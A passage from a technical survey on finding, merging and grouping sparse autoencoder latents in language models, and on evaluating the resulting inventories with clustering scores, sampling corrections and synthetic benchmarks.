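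It would also find many latents that are not duplicates. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in similar contexts and are rarely active on the same token. The same would be true of latents for "increase" and "decrease", which the method would confuse for the same reason that DIRT confused "solves" with "worsens".

Yates and Etzioni's filter would probably not help here because it relies on a habit of writers. The sparsity penalty discourages duplicate latents from being active on the same token, but not from being active in the same sentence. A sentence can easily contain both "the" and "whose", so the filter could reject a real duplicate. Comparing the effects of adding each latent's direction, as Zhang and Wang did, is a more promising way to tell copies from alternatives.

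Checking for co-activation is still necessary, because two identical latents at half strength are always active together. A search by shared contexts would add candidates to those found by co-activation, but it requires enough text. RESOLVER considered only phrases that occurred at least 25 times, and a latent that is active once in a million tokens would reach that count in about 25 million tokens.

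### When one latent implies another

Suppose latent A fires on 1,000 tokens, latent B fires on 400, and both fire on 380. Since A fires on 95% of B's tokens and B fires on only 38% of A's, B nearly implies A, but A does not imply B. This suggests that B stands for a special case of A rather than a synonym.

Co-activation cannot show the difference. If all activations are equally strong, the pair has a co-activation of 380/√(1,000 × 400) = 0.60. Two latents of equal breadth can have the same value:

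| Active tokens | Shared tokens | Co-activation | First active where second is | Second active where first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 400 | 380 | 0.60 | 95% | 38% |
| 632 and 632 | 380 | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |

Galárraga and colleagues' method scores each pair by its weaker implication, which gives 0.38 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second. The inventory is more useful if it keeps both percentages, because a user can then merge pairs whose members imply each other and place B under A.

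AMIE's correction for missing facts is unnecessary for latents, since the SAE gives an activation for every latent on every token. But the percentages need to be compared with chance. If A were active on 95% of all tokens, we would expect it to be active on about 95% of B's tokens even if the two were unrelated.

Absorption is a more serious problem. A latent for "short" should imply the latent for "starts with S", but Chanin and colleagues found that the "starts with S" latent was inactive on that word. When measured by activity, the implication therefore has a confidence of zero, even though "short" always starts with S. A probe trained to detect an initial S would recover the implication, as would checking whether the direction of the "short" latent contains a "starts with S" component.

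Work on relation phrases has also often ignored the direction of implication. Liu and colleagues give "be a member of" and "be an early member of" as phrases with the same meaning, though only the second implies the first. In the COMBO benchmark, the group for "spouse of" includes "widow of", "second husband" and "lover". A high score on COMBO therefore shows that a method can sort phrases under broad relations, not that it can recognize synonyms.

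### What could play the part of a dictionary?

WordNet and paraphrase databases contain human judgements about which words mean the same thing. For latents, three kinds of evidence could partly substitute for these judgements.

CMVC starts with synonym pairs from other resources and uses them to improve its vectors. The most direct counterpart for latents is a small set of pairs that have passed removal tests, which could be used to train a matcher or set its thresholds.

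Labelled examples of known concepts could also help group latents. If two latents both respond to the concept that a probe detects, they are candidates for the same group, much like two phrases that link to the same Wikidata relation. This works for concepts that are easy to label, such as first letters or parts of speech. It can't help with features that nobody has thought to label, and finding those is a main reason to use an unsupervised method.

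Other dictionaries for the same model could also help. If two latents in one dictionary both match a single latent in another, that is evidence that the two are linked, though the link may be splitting instead of duplication.

CESI's soft penalty seems a sensible way to use any of these, since all of them will sometimes be wrong. Vashishth and colleagues also checked whether their most useful resource, which linked noun phrases to Wikipedia, hurt performance on the many phrases it missed. It did not, with a pairwise F1 on those phrases of 81.5 with the resource and 80.7 without it. It would be worth testing in the same way whether evidence about known concepts makes the grouping of all the other latents worse.

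Adding such outside information to word vectors did not improve the grouping of relation phrases on COMBO, which is a reason not to rely on it too much. A list that pairs phrases without regard to context can't help with a phrase such as "in", which expresses several relations. A list of paired latents would have the same weakness for polysemantic latents.

### Keeping every phrase

Implications can also be used without merging phrases. An entailment graph keeps each phrase as a separate point and draws an arrow from one phrase to another if the first implies the second. One such collection from 2012 has 52 million implications, including one from "shoots" to "kills". As that example shows, the implications are likely rather than certain. Phrases with arrows in both directions are synonyms, and a user who wants a shorter list can merge only those.

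To build the graph, a program scores each possible arrow and then searches for the best transitive set of arrows, in which C implies A whenever C implies B and B implies A. A simple version rates a set by adding up the scores of its arrows and subtracting a fixed penalty for each one.

Such a graph can restore links between latents that absorption has hidden. Suppose A stands for "starts with S", B for "starts with Sh" and C for "short", with the same counts for A and B as before. C fires on 20 tokens, exactly those where B is active without A. C then implies B with a confidence of 1, and B implies A with 0.95, but C implies A with 0. With a penalty of 0.4 per arrow, keeping all three arrows gives the best total, 0.75, and restores the hidden link from C to A. With a penalty of 0.5, dropping the arrow from B to A is better. The result therefore depends on a penalty the user has to choose,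 and a restored arrow is only a hypothesis until a probe or an intervention confirms it.

Universal schema, introduced in 2013, also keeps all the phrases. It arranges the data in a table with a row for each pair of nouns and a column for each relation phrase, and adds columns for the relations of a curated database. Each row and each column gets a vector, and training fits them so that

probability that phrase r joins x and y = logistic(vₓᵧ · vᵣ)

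where the logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model can then predict facts that the text leaves out. From "is the capital of", for instance, it may learn to predict "is a city in" without predicting the reverse.

A similar table for latents could have tokens in context as rows and latents as columns, with extra columns for labeled concepts. A high prediction for a latent that was in fact inactive would suggest possible absorption, or that a duplicate latent fired instead in that context. But an empty cell in a table of phrases often means only that nobody wrote the fact down, while a latent's zero is measured, and most such zeros are correct. A model that predicts activity in too many of these cells would link latents that merely appear in similar text.

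## How are latents merged and grouped today?

A user who has found latents that belong together can delete the copies, replace several latents with one, or give the group a common label and keep every member. Deleting or replacing latents changes the dictionary's reconstructions. Most current methods only add labels, which affect how people read the dictionary but leave its reconstructions unchanged.

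### What a merge costs

Deleting one of two latents can do harm even if their directions are identical. If both are always active together at half strength, the remaining latent adds only half of what the pair did, unless the user doubles its activity. If they are active in different contexts, deleting one removes the feature from the contexts where that latent was active. Deletion is safer when the aim is only to count features. For example, Choi and colleagues report the "usable" fraction of a dictionary, which leaves out duplicates and latents that are never active.

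Replacing two latents that have the same direction d loses nothing, because

f₁d + f₂d = (f₁ + f₂)d

If two latents are never active together, the merged latent is active wherever either of them was. But it needs both encoder rules, because a single rule of the usual form may not be able to respond to "the" and to possessives without also responding to other words.

If the directions differ, some loss is usually unavoidable. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, and a user replaces both with their mean, rescaled to length 1. Even if the merged latent is active at the best possible strength, the squared error on a token is

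error = (f₁ − f₂)² × (1 − c)/2

When both latents are equally active, the error is zero, because their sum lies along the mean. When only one is active, the merge loses a share (1 − c)/2 of its energy (its squared activity). For Zhang and Wang's sharded pair, with a similarity of 0.74, that would be about 13% of each latent's energy. Deleting one latent and letting the other stand in for it costs more, a share 1 − c² of the deleted latent's energy:

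| Cosine similarity | Replace both with their mean | Delete one and let the other stand in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15% of each | 51% of the deleted latent |
| 0.9 | 5% of each | 19% of the deleted latent |
| 0.99 | 0.5% of each | 2% of the deleted latent |

The loss grows with the size of the group. If n latents all have similarity c with one another and only one is active at a time, each loses (n − 1)(1 − c)/n. For ten latents with a similarity of 0.7, that is 27%.

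Merging two latents into one direction can lose a much larger share of the rare latent's energy than of the pair's combined energy. Suppose one latent contributes nine times as much energy as the other, their similarity is 0.7, and they are never active together. The single direction with the smallest total error lies close to the common latent. Replacing both latents with it loses only 4.8% of their combined energy but 45% of the rare latent's, which a user who checks only the average reconstruction error would hardly notice.

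Further training may repair some of this damage, as it may have done for the dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues pooled from many runs. *C²R* (2026) instead encourages merging during the original training. It penalizes the sum of the norms of the latents' activities, which rises when one latent's activity is divided between two. For example, a latent active at strength 1 on 100 tokens has a norm of 10, while two latents that split those tokens equally have norms of 7.1 each, or 14.1 together. The penalty would force independent features to merge if it were applied to random pairs, so *C²R* applies it most strongly to latents with similar decoder directions. This protects perpendicular features, but two distinct features with similar directions could still be merged.

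### Supernodes drawn by hand

Researchers most often group latents when they draw diagrams of a model's computation. An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to the output on one prompt and how much each latent influenced the others. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that even a short factual prompt can involve 600 to 5,000 latents in Gemma 2 2B. To make the graph readable, researchers group latents with similar roles into supernodes.

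A much-studied example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which models complete with "Austin". The diagram typically leads from a supernode for Dallas through one for Texas to one that promotes the word "Austin". A hand-made version on Neuronpedia groups 21 latents into five supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours.

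The latents in a supernode need not be duplicates. They may come from different layers, and some have several meanings, only one of which matters for the prompt. Two latents that belong in the same group in one diagram may therefore need to be separated in another.

### Grouping by context

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) groups latents by the contexts in which they are most active. For each latent, the method takes the tokens on which it is most active and weights each token by its share of the total activity. It represents each token by the model's activations at all layers, joined into one vector, so that latents from different layers can be described in the same coordinates.

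Each latent is now a cloud of weighted points. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

distance = minimum of the sum of (mass moved from p to q) × (distance from p to q)

This is optimal transport, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries, but here the mass moves between the contexts of two latents.

Comparing whole clouds can reveal differences that are lost in an average. For example, suppose contexts lie on a line, with one latent active equally at positions 0 and 10 and another active only at position 5. Their averages coincide, but the transport distance is 5 because all the mass has to move 5 units. Once the program has all the distances, it applies agglomerative clustering until it reaches the number of supernodes the user chose.

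To test the groups, Cao and colleagues built graphs for 200 prompts and drew two sets of three latents from each supernode. A language model wrote a caption for the supernode from one set, then tried to pick out the other set after it was mixed with three latents from elsewhere. Random guessing should be right about half the time.

| Basis for grouping | Gemma 2 2B, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
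|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport between contexts | 60.5% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Average of the contexts | 56.4% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 71.0% |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 51.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 71.8% |
| Distance between scaled decoder directions | 54.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Grouping by a language model | 58.2% | 65.4% | Not run | Not run |

Transport beats cosine similarity by almost nine points on Gemma. On GPT-2, the two are about equal with 50 latents, and transport leads by only about two points with 200. Much of the gain on Gemma remains when each cloud is reduced to its average, so the common coordinates probably matter at least as much as the transport. A score of 60.5% is also not far above guessing.

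The method did better in a test of fine distinctions. Cao and colleagues recorded how latents in one layer of Gemma responded to the hundred sums of two single-digit numbers, such as "5 + 3 =". The correct meaning of a latent is visible in its pattern of responses. Some latents, for instance, respond only when the first number is 5. Ten volunteers rated the matches each method proposed for 100 latents, without knowing which method had produced them, and scored the transport matches well above the others.

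But this distance ignores what a latent adds. Two latents that are active on the same tokens in the same proportions have a distance of zero, even if one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely.

### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, designed their method to keep such opposites apart. They applied it to individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not to SAE latents, but it could work with either. For each prompt, they describe a unit with activity f by two lists. One states how much each input token xᵢ contributed to the unit's activity, and the other how much the unit contributed to the score yⱼ of each candidate next token:

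input attribution = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

output contribution = f × ∂yⱼ/∂f

For two units, let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and o that of their output lists. Arora and colleagues set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ao/(a + o)

The similarity is the harmonic mean of a and o, or zero if both are zero. An ordinary average can hide a mismatch between the two. With a = 0.9 and o = 0.1, the average is 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.18. With a = 0.9 and o = −0.8, the harmonic mean is zero. The program averages these similarities over all prompts whose graphs contain both units. It then applies spectral clustering, which uses the links between units to place strongly connected ones near each other and then divides them into groups with k-means. The user chooses the number of groups.

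On prompts about state capitals, with 64 groups, the method put almost no pairs with entirely opposite effects in the same group. Running k-means directly on the lists did so for 10.3% of pairs and produced groups of very uneven size. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for compact, well-separated groups, was 0.02 for k-means and 0.19 for the new method, so even the new method's groups are only loosely separated. These scores come from the same lists that the clustering used, so they are weak evidence that the groups reflect how the model works.

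Interventions provide more independent evidence. On the Dallas prompt, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled as capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. A third group seemed to suppress southern capitals, and switching it off raised Austin to 98.4%. If that group had been merged with units that promote Austin, an edit to the merged group would have mixed two opposing effects. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off.

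Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous medical advice. Without intervention, 28% of answers were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. These edits also made more answers incoherent (21% and 13% respectively, up from 5%), so not all of their effect was specific to medical advice.

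### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach and asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the grouping. It first describes each latent from five texts that activate the latent and from the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. It then forms supernodes in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, names supernodes and assigns latents to them.
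2. It goes through the remaining latents in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing supernode, starts a new one (which is rare) or stays ungrouped.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced latents.

The model is told to judge similarity relative to the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, latents for other southern states might share a supernode while those for Texas have their own. Latents that promote a particular output may be grouped only with one another. Annotating a graph of about 80 latents costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one of about 585 costs 61 cents.

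Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a supernode and had to pick, from ten descriptions of latents, the only one that belonged to the supernode. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a member of the supernode.

| Grouping | Finding the latent | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
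| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential latents | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The test with latents favours GPT-5 mini, because it formed its groups by reading descriptions and the test also uses descriptions. The two are about equal on the test with texts, which is fairer.

On 100 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, the method found a supernode for that step 97 times. Suppressing those supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. Reading descriptions works for Texas, which has an obvious name, but may not distinguish two latents that both appear to be about addition. The method also ignores each latent's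 layer, position and links to other latents in the graph.

### Comparing groups with random ones

The effect of intervening on a group of latents is hard to interpret without a random group for comparison. Birardi and Paulo made this comparison in a study of cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. For each graph, they ran four or five related prompts, gave each latent a role and a name based on how it responded, and grouped latents with the same role and name into a supernode.

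They then tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random groups with the same number of latents in each layer worked for 0.7%, and the most influential latents, chosen without regard to their labels, worked for 4.2%. For questions about books, companies and paintings, the success rates were 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9%. For each rate, a pair counted as a success if any combination of its supernodes worked after a search for the best strength, so a user with one fixed setting should expect lower rates.

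With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded when starting from 40 of the other 49 states, and the hand-made groups succeeded from 38. Both tests used automatic groups for the original state because nobody had annotated those graphs by hand.

Birardi and Paulo used random groups as their main comparison because, they said, the field had no canonical baseline for clustering features. The automatic methods described here all date from 2026, and each uses a different test. Scores of 60.5% in Cao and colleagues' test and 83.1% in Patel and colleagues' test therefore do not show which method forms better groups.

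### Merging latents into topics

Someone who wants to sort documents by theme may need only 50 or 100 groups. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) form such groups from an SAE with 3,072 latents, trained on vectors that each represent a whole document or image. They leave the SAE unchanged and learn, for each latent, how likely each word is to appear in a document. A separate distribution accounts for common words, so the latents' word distributions don't need to.

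Each latent then gets a vector, the average of ordinary word embeddings weighted by its word probabilities. K-means groups these vectors into as many topics as the user wants. The words of a topic are the average of its members' words, weighted by how active each latent is:

P(word | topic) = sum of P(word | latent) × P(latent) / sum of P(latent)

If one latent gives "beach" a probability of 0.3 and accounts for 2% of the total activity, and another gives it 0.1 and accounts for 1%, a topic made up of these two latents gives it the activity-weighted average, (0.006 + 0.001)/0.03 ≈ 0.23.

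Girrbach and Akata tested the topics by mixing five of a topic's main words with one word from another topic and asking a language model to find the intruder, which guessing would do one time in six. Averaged over five text collections, the language model found the intruder 54.3% of the time with 50 topics and 40.5% with 500, compared with 44.6% and 31.8% for the best competing topic models. On three image collections, the lead over the best competitor was small with 50 topics (42.6% against 42.3%) and larger with 500 (36.5% against 31.1%).

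These results support using topics to browse documents, but not to remove duplicate latents. Latents for beaches and sailing may belong in one topic without being interchangeable. Some image latents also represent things that captions describe poorly, and the method tends to link these latents to common words, which could put them in the wrong topic.

### Grouping pieces of a model's weights

Parameter decomposition breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

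W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent detects one direction v in its input and writes another direction u to its output. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how necessary the subcomponent is on a given token. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced this measure. In a language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 mattered on an average token.

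One mechanism may involve several weight matrices, but each subcomponent belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a way to group subcomponents that matter at the same time. A group counts as important on a token if any of its members is. The method looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + αr)

Here, s is the number of tokens on which the group matters, k is the number of groups and r is the number of subcomponents in the group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name a group, and α sets the penalty for inspecting each of its members.

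Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 1. Two subcomponents that each matter on 100 tokens take 2 × 100 × 11 = 2,200 bits if they stay separate. Merging them lowers the total to 100 × 12 = 1,200 bits if they always matter on the same tokens, but raises it to 200 × 12 = 2,400 bits if they never do. Merging lowers the total if they share at least 17 of their 100 tokens, or at least 67 if α is 10. Unlike a search for duplicates, this method joins subcomponents that matter on the same tokens, and it would keep two copies separate if they mattered in different contexts.

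The program starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random but strongly favouring the merges that lower the objective most. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where further merging began to raise the objective. Merging loses nothing here because the members of a group add up to a larger piece of the weights.

There is little evidence so far that the groups are useful. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used them, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Groups matched slightly better across training runs than single subcomponents did, with an average similarity to the closest match of 0.318 compared with 0.283.

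Parameter decomposition may also need less merging. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57% of a transcoder's latents had more than one match in a version eight times as large. For subcomponents, the figure was 2.7%. But subcomponents from different runs were generally not very similar, so the low figure may partly reflect a lack of any close matches.

### Groups for one prompt and groups for an inventory

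Most of these methods keep every unit and its contribution, so users can undo a bad grouping.

| Method | Evidence | Type of group | Is the computation preserved? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a mean | Decoder directions | One new latent | Only if the directions are identical or the activities are always equal | Calculation |
| Cao and colleagues | Contexts of strongest activity | Separate groups for one prompt | Yes | A language model identifies members |
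| Arora and colleagues | Causes and effects | Separate groups for a set of prompts | Yes | Cluster scores and interventions |
| Patel and colleagues | Descriptions | Named groups for one prompt, with some latents left out | Yes | Comparison with human groups, and interventions |
| Birardi and Paulo | Responses to related prompts | Latents with the same role and name | Yes | Swapped answers, compared with random groups |
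| Girrbach and Akata | Associated words | Topics for a collection | The SAE is unchanged, but topics average the word lists | A language model finds intruder words |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Joint importance | Parts of one mechanism | Yes, members add up exactly | Similarity across training runs |

A supernode for one prompt is not yet an entry in an inventory, since its members may have little in common elsewhere. Cao and colleagues suggest a way to find more general groups. They group the latents in many graphs for similar tasks, then count how often two latents share a supernode:

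score = graphs where they share a supernode / graphs that contain either latent

Suppose two latents appear in 40 and 30 graphs, and share a supernode in all 20 graphs that contain both. Together they appear in 50 different graphs, so their score is 20/50 = 0.4. Spectral clustering on these scores then produces groups that recur across prompts. For prompts that continue a numbered sequence, one group responded to opening brackets and another detected the repeating pattern. Cao and colleagues show a few such groups but do not measure how often the method finds meaningful ones.

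## How can a merged inventory be checked?

A merged inventory may group latents that differ or leave duplicates separate. Researchers who match records or phrases measure both errors by comparing their groups with correct groups worked out by hand. Nobody has the correct groups for a language model's latents, so a check has to combine several kinds of weaker evidence.

### Scoring groups against known answers

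Suppose the correct groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and a program produces {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Its only mistake is to put c in the wrong group.

Pairwise scores count the pairs inside groups. The program joins four pairs (ab, cd, ce and de), and two of them are correct, so its precision is 0.5. The correct groups contain four pairs (ab, ac, bc and de), and the program found two of them, so its recall is also 0.5.

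B-cubed scoring starts with a precision and a recall for each item. An item's precision is the share of its predicted group that belongs with it, counting the item itself. Its recall is the share of its correct group that the program placed with it.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| b | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| d | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| e | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 |

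Some papers define the average differently. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives every correct group the same weight, whatever its size. On this example, that changes the precision to 0.72 and the recall to 0.78.

Work on open knowledge bases also uses macro and micro scores. Macro precision is the share of predicted groups whose members all belong together. This is true of {a, b} but not of {c, d, e}, so macro precision is 0.5. Micro precision is the share of items that fit when each predicted group is matched to the correct group it overlaps most. Two items fit in each predicted group, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. Swapping the predicted and correct groups gives macro and micro recall, which are also 0.5 and 0.8 in this example.

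These scores can differ widely. Vashishth and colleagues tested Galárraga and colleagues' rare-word method for noun phrases on three datasets. On the smallest, its macro, micro and pairwise F1 scores were all between 94 and 99. On the dataset with the most entities, they were 71.6, 50.8 and 0.5. A few very large false groups could cause this, because a false group of 1,000 phrases can add as many as 499,500 wrong pairs but counts as only one impure group. The pairwise score is therefore useful for detecting chaining.

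Counting pairs can also mislead because it gives large groups more weight. Removing one latent from a group of five loses four correct pairs, as many as breaking up four separate pairs of duplicates. Across the 13 latents in these five groups, B-cubed recall falls by 0.12 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

B-cubed scores, on the other hand, are inflated when many latents have no duplicate. If a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 5,000 separate pairs of duplicates, a program that merges nothing has a B-cubed precision of 1 and a recall of 0.69, for an F1 score of 0.82, even though its pairwise recall is zero. Any report of a B-cubed score should therefore include the score for merging nothing.

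Macro scores work best for small groups, because one stray member makes a whole group impure. Jiang and colleagues did not use them for relation phrases, because the correct groups are large. For groups that overlap, they matched each correct group with the most similar predicted group, then divided the number of members the two share by the number that appear in either group. If the correct "blue" group contains two "blue" latents and "blue square", and the inventory groups only the two "blue" latents, the score is 2/3. This method would work for composed latents such as "blue square", which can belong to more than one group.

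### Why a small benchmark looks too good

Suppose a matching rule finds every pair of duplicate latents but also wrongly joins one in 10,000 pairs that aren't duplicates. A researcher tests it on 200 latents that form 100 known duplicate pairs, then applies it to a whole dictionary.

| | Benchmark | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 200 | 16,384 |
| Duplicate pairs, all found | 100 | 5,000 |
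| Other pairs | 19,800 | About 134 million |
| Pairs wrongly joined | About 2 | About 13,400 |
| Precision | 98% | 27% |

The rule is the same in both columns, but the whole dictionary has far more pairs that it can wrongly join.

Binette, York and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, which draws on their work at PatentsView, a public database that groups United States patents by inventor. In a toy experiment, they sampled some of the correct groups and measured precision on the sampled records alone. The estimates were usually near 100% and never below 80%, although the true precision was 52%. Most people with similar names were missing from the sample, so the program had few chances to confuse them.

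### Estimating accuracy from sampled groups

The remedy is to sample correct groups but count the program's links to the entire database. A reviewer draws a record at random, looks at the group the program gave it, takes out the records that don't belong, and searches the whole database for any that are missing. The result is one fully resolved group. For each such group, let s be its size, t the number of pairs that the program joined inside it, and o the number of pairs that the program joined across its boundary. Then

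estimated precision = sum of t/s / sum of (t + o/2)/s

Dividing by s corrects for the higher chance of drawing a random record from a large group. Each link across the boundary counts as half because it also crosses the boundary of another group.

In the five-item example, suppose the reviewer has resolved only {a, b, c}. The program joined a to b inside this group and joined c to d and e outside it. A researcher who counted only the links among a, b and c would find one correct link and report 100% precision. The formula gives 1/(1 + 2/2) = 0.5, which is the true precision.

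To test the method, Binette and colleagues treated PatentsView's existing groups as correct, moved some records to wrong groups, and estimated the resulting precision from samples. The uncorrected estimate was too high by 10 to 37 percentage points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4 to 6 points for 100 sampled inventors and 2 to 3 points for 400. Recall needed little correction because it depends only on pairs inside the correct groups, which the reviewer has already resolved.

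Two employees then each resolved the groups of 100 real inventors. Their work gave estimates of 88% and 87% for precision and 95% and 96% for recall. An earlier report had found both measures nearly perfect. The new estimates may still be slightly too high, since the employees started from the program's groups and probably missed some of its errors.

The same sampling would work for a dictionary. Resolving one group of three latents among 16,384 identifies three matching pairs and 49,143 non-matching ones. In their 2024 framework, Binette and colleagues also compare error rates between kinds of inventors, and a user could likewise compare rare latents with common ones. They warn against discarding all records outside a subgroup before measuring its error rate, because that hides false links between the subgroup and the rest.

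A reviewer can recognize an inventor by employer, city and co-inventors, and can in principle ask the person, but has no such way to settle whether two latents represent the same feature.

### What could replace the correct answers

Five kinds of evidence could partly replace a set of correct groups. Agreement between training runs could be a sixth, but its reliability is doubtful because duplicates can inflate it.

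| Evidence | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known features | Wrong merges and missed duplicates, in exact numbers | Whether a real model's features resemble the synthetic ones |
| Judgments by people or language models | Groups whose members clearly respond to different things | Duplicates that nobody showed to the judges, and different effects behind similar descriptions |
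| Predictions of activity on new text | Group labels that are too broad or too narrow | Differences in effect |
| Reconstruction before and after merging | Information lost by deleting or replacing latents | Wrong groups that only add a label, and duplicates left apart |
| Interventions before and after merging | Members with different effects on the output | Differences that appear only on inputs outside the test |

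A user can calculate all the scores above only on synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a large dataset of artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features. They regard success on it as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to build SAEs of known quality. One has 4,096 latents that exactly match the directions and activities of 4,096 true features. A user could add copies, splits and absorbed pairs to it and check whether a merging procedure finds them. Another SAE in the paper has its decoder directions shuffled among its latents. A procedure that compares only decoder directions would merge the same directions in this broken SAE as in the intact one.

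Synthetic tests also show that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that generated them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

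The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in a real model. On the more realistic *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK again recovered features best. Since merging cannot add missing features, an inventory's share of recovered features should be reported separately from the quality of its groups.

### Good descriptions from random parts

Researchers usually judge a latent meaningful if a description of it predicts which texts activate it, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, the two sets of latents had similar description scores and reconstruction quality.

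*SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs for a trained model had only slightly higher description scores than SAEs for a random model, but were clearly better on most tests that use labelled concepts. One of these tests favoured the random model, but this result may be misleading because the test's classifiers started from much lower accuracy on that model.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their three baselines were:

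- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns its activation thresholds and its decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

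| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the description test, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each SAE and used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent (half did). It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Even with a frozen encoder, its accuracy was above 70% for about 30% of latents.

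No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure, so the paper's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The baselines also learn a good deal, because both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

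The description result still matters for merging. If a latent can receive a good description while its direction stays close to a random one, a good description does not show that the model uses that direction.

A balanced test, with equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate a group, can also overstate how precise the group's label is on ordinary text. Suppose a label matches 90% of the texts that activate the group and 10% of those that don't. In the balanced test, 90% of the texts it matches activate the group. If only 1% of ordinary texts activate the group, that share falls to about 8%.

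### Latents that miss their own concept

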